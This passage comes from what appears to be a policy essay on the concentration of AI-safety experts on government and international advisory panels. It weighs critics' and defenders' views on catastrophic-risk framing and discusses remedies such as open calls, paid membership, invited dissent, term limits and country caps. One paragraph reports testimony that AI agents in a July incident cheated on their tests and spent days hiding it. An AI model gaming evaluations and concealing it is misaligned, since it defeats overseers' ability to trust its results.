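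Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In 2023, by contrast, critics of the fellows thought that talk of catastrophe was the distraction.

Members' offices could prevent much of this suspicion by publishing the name, subject and funder of every outside fellow. An office should also keep fellows away from bills in which their funder has a direct financial stake. Both rules should apply equally to foundations and companies.

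### Does the focus on catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Critics of this focus point first to harms that are already documented. Police have arrested innocent people after face recognition software picked the wrong person, and AI has made it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent. A committee has limited hearing time, and time it spends on a hypothetical takeover can't go to these harms. The forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to test, and a group of experts who know each other can make them seem better supported than they are. Some critics add that developers would rather the discussion be about distant dangers than about lawsuits over their current products.

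Defenders reply that a society can learn from a wrongful arrest and change the rules, but may get no second chance after a catastrophe. Even a 1% chance of an event that kills 800 million people means eight million deaths on average. Some of the evidence also comes from actual events. Chris Painter testified that the agents in the July incident spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests, and Hobbhahn told the same hearing, "These are our warning shots," as Liu reports. Defenders also point out that reporting rules and independent tests can catch both ordinary and catastrophic failures.

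In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether worry about existential risk reduces worry about immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about committees, because hearing schedules have fixed limits that a person's concern does not.

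A committee can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously and still check how many of its hearings are devoted to it. If five of its six AI hearings this year were about loss of control, the critics have a point about that committee, even if the warnings are well founded.

### The case for recognised experts

Staff who can't judge a technical argument themselves need some sign of an adviser's competence, and a long record is a reasonable one. The UN describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist. Hundreds of specialists have had the chance to find mistakes in his work, so he is a less risky choice than an unknown adviser with a confident manner, though his citations don't make him right about policy.

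Familiar experts also provide continuity. Someone who worked on last year's report can tell whether a new result is surprising or a repeat, whereas a panel of forty newcomers would spend months catching up. Shared members can also help different bodies use the same definitions and avoid duplicating work. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's panel, reviewed the international report, so he probably has a good idea of which questions it left open.

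A respected expert's name on a report can make the public more willing to trust it and journalists more likely to cover it. The same report by unknown researchers might reach almost nobody. But the name helps less with trust once the expert has taken sides in a political dispute, because people on the other side may distrust the report too.

Few people have inside knowledge of the most advanced AI systems, and those who do are often the experts whose names recur. Part of Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. He now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that wants independent auditors to examine AI companies (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Excluding such people to bring in new names would lose experience that is very hard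 to replace.

Brundage's case also shows why staff should trace where a recommendation comes from. He reviewed the California report, which favoured outside evaluation, and sits on the EU's panel, which advises on how to evaluate models. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* quotes him at an event that promoted independent assurance of AI to Congress. Many other experts support independent evaluation, and it may well be a good idea. But a legislator who hears it recommended in Sacramento, Brussels and Washington should check whether three groups reached that view separately or got it from some of the same people.

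On balance, most panels should include some well-known experts but not consist entirely of them. These experts are most useful on questions where they have done recent work, and least useful when staff invite them mainly to attract media coverage.

### What reduces concentration

No one has properly tested the usual remedies on AI panels, so the evidence comes from comparisons between existing bodies and from other fields.

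| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open calls | Staff time | Suggestive: most members of the EU and UN panels are on no other list |
| Paid time and travel | Money | Indirect, from jury service |
| Invited dissent | One or two places | Small experiments on group decisions |
| Rotating reviewers | A little staff time | No direct test |
| Term limits | Lost experience | No direct test |
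| Country caps | Sometimes a better candidate | They spread nationalities but not employers or funders |

**Open calls** seem to bring in new people. The United Nations received applications from more than 140 countries, and 36 of the 40 people it appointed are on none of the other four lists. The EU's panel also used an open call, and 50 of its 60 members are on no other list, compared with 17 of the 24 California reviewers. Open calls don't fully explain this, because nationality rules also kept many of the best-known American and British experts off both panels. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of 2,600 applications, they would need 650 hours, or about four months of one person's work. That is a lot of staff time for a parliamentary committee, but not for a panel that will last for years.

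**Paying members** lets people without a secure salary answer an open call. Paying 40 members an illustrative $500 a day for 30 days a year would cost $600,000 annually. In 2022, San Francisco began paying low-income jurors $100 a day, and most of those who answered a survey said they could not have served without it. Expert panels differ from juries, but lost income can keep people from serving on either. For hearings, paying for travel or allowing evidence by video would remove a smaller barrier at much lower cost.

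**Inviting a dissenter** probably brings the most benefit for the effort in a single hearing. The dissenter should sincerely hold the opposing view. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. The participants were not legislators, so the size of the effect may differ in a hearing. A panel also has to decide beforehand how it will handle disagreement. UNRIC reports that when the UN appointed its panel, one speaker urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

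The organisers of an annual report could rotate reviewers at almost no cost by requiring half of them to be new each year. The other half would stay to check whether the authors had fixed old problems. This would give more people the experience to write or chair later editions.

**Term limits** are harder to get right. Members of the UN's panel serve for three years, and all their terms end on 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations Information Center. If most of them left together, the panel would lose its institutional memory at once, so replacing about a third of the members each year would be better. EU panel members serve 24-month terms that the Commission can renew. Renewable terms let the Commission drop inactive members but don't guarantee that anyone new will join.

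Limiting how many posts one person can hold at once would address concentration more directly. For example, governments could agree that nobody should chair two major AI panels at the same time. Bengio would then have to give up one of his two leading roles, and his replacement might be less able. But he could still advise both bodies, and neither would depend so heavily on his time or reputation.

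**Country caps** do the least to reduce shared errors. Hobbhahn is German and Stix is Austrian, so they count separately towards the EU panel's limit of three people per country, even though the international report lists Stix at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs. A cap may still be worth having because it helps more countries trust the result. A panel would get more independent opinions by limiting how many members share an employer or main funder.
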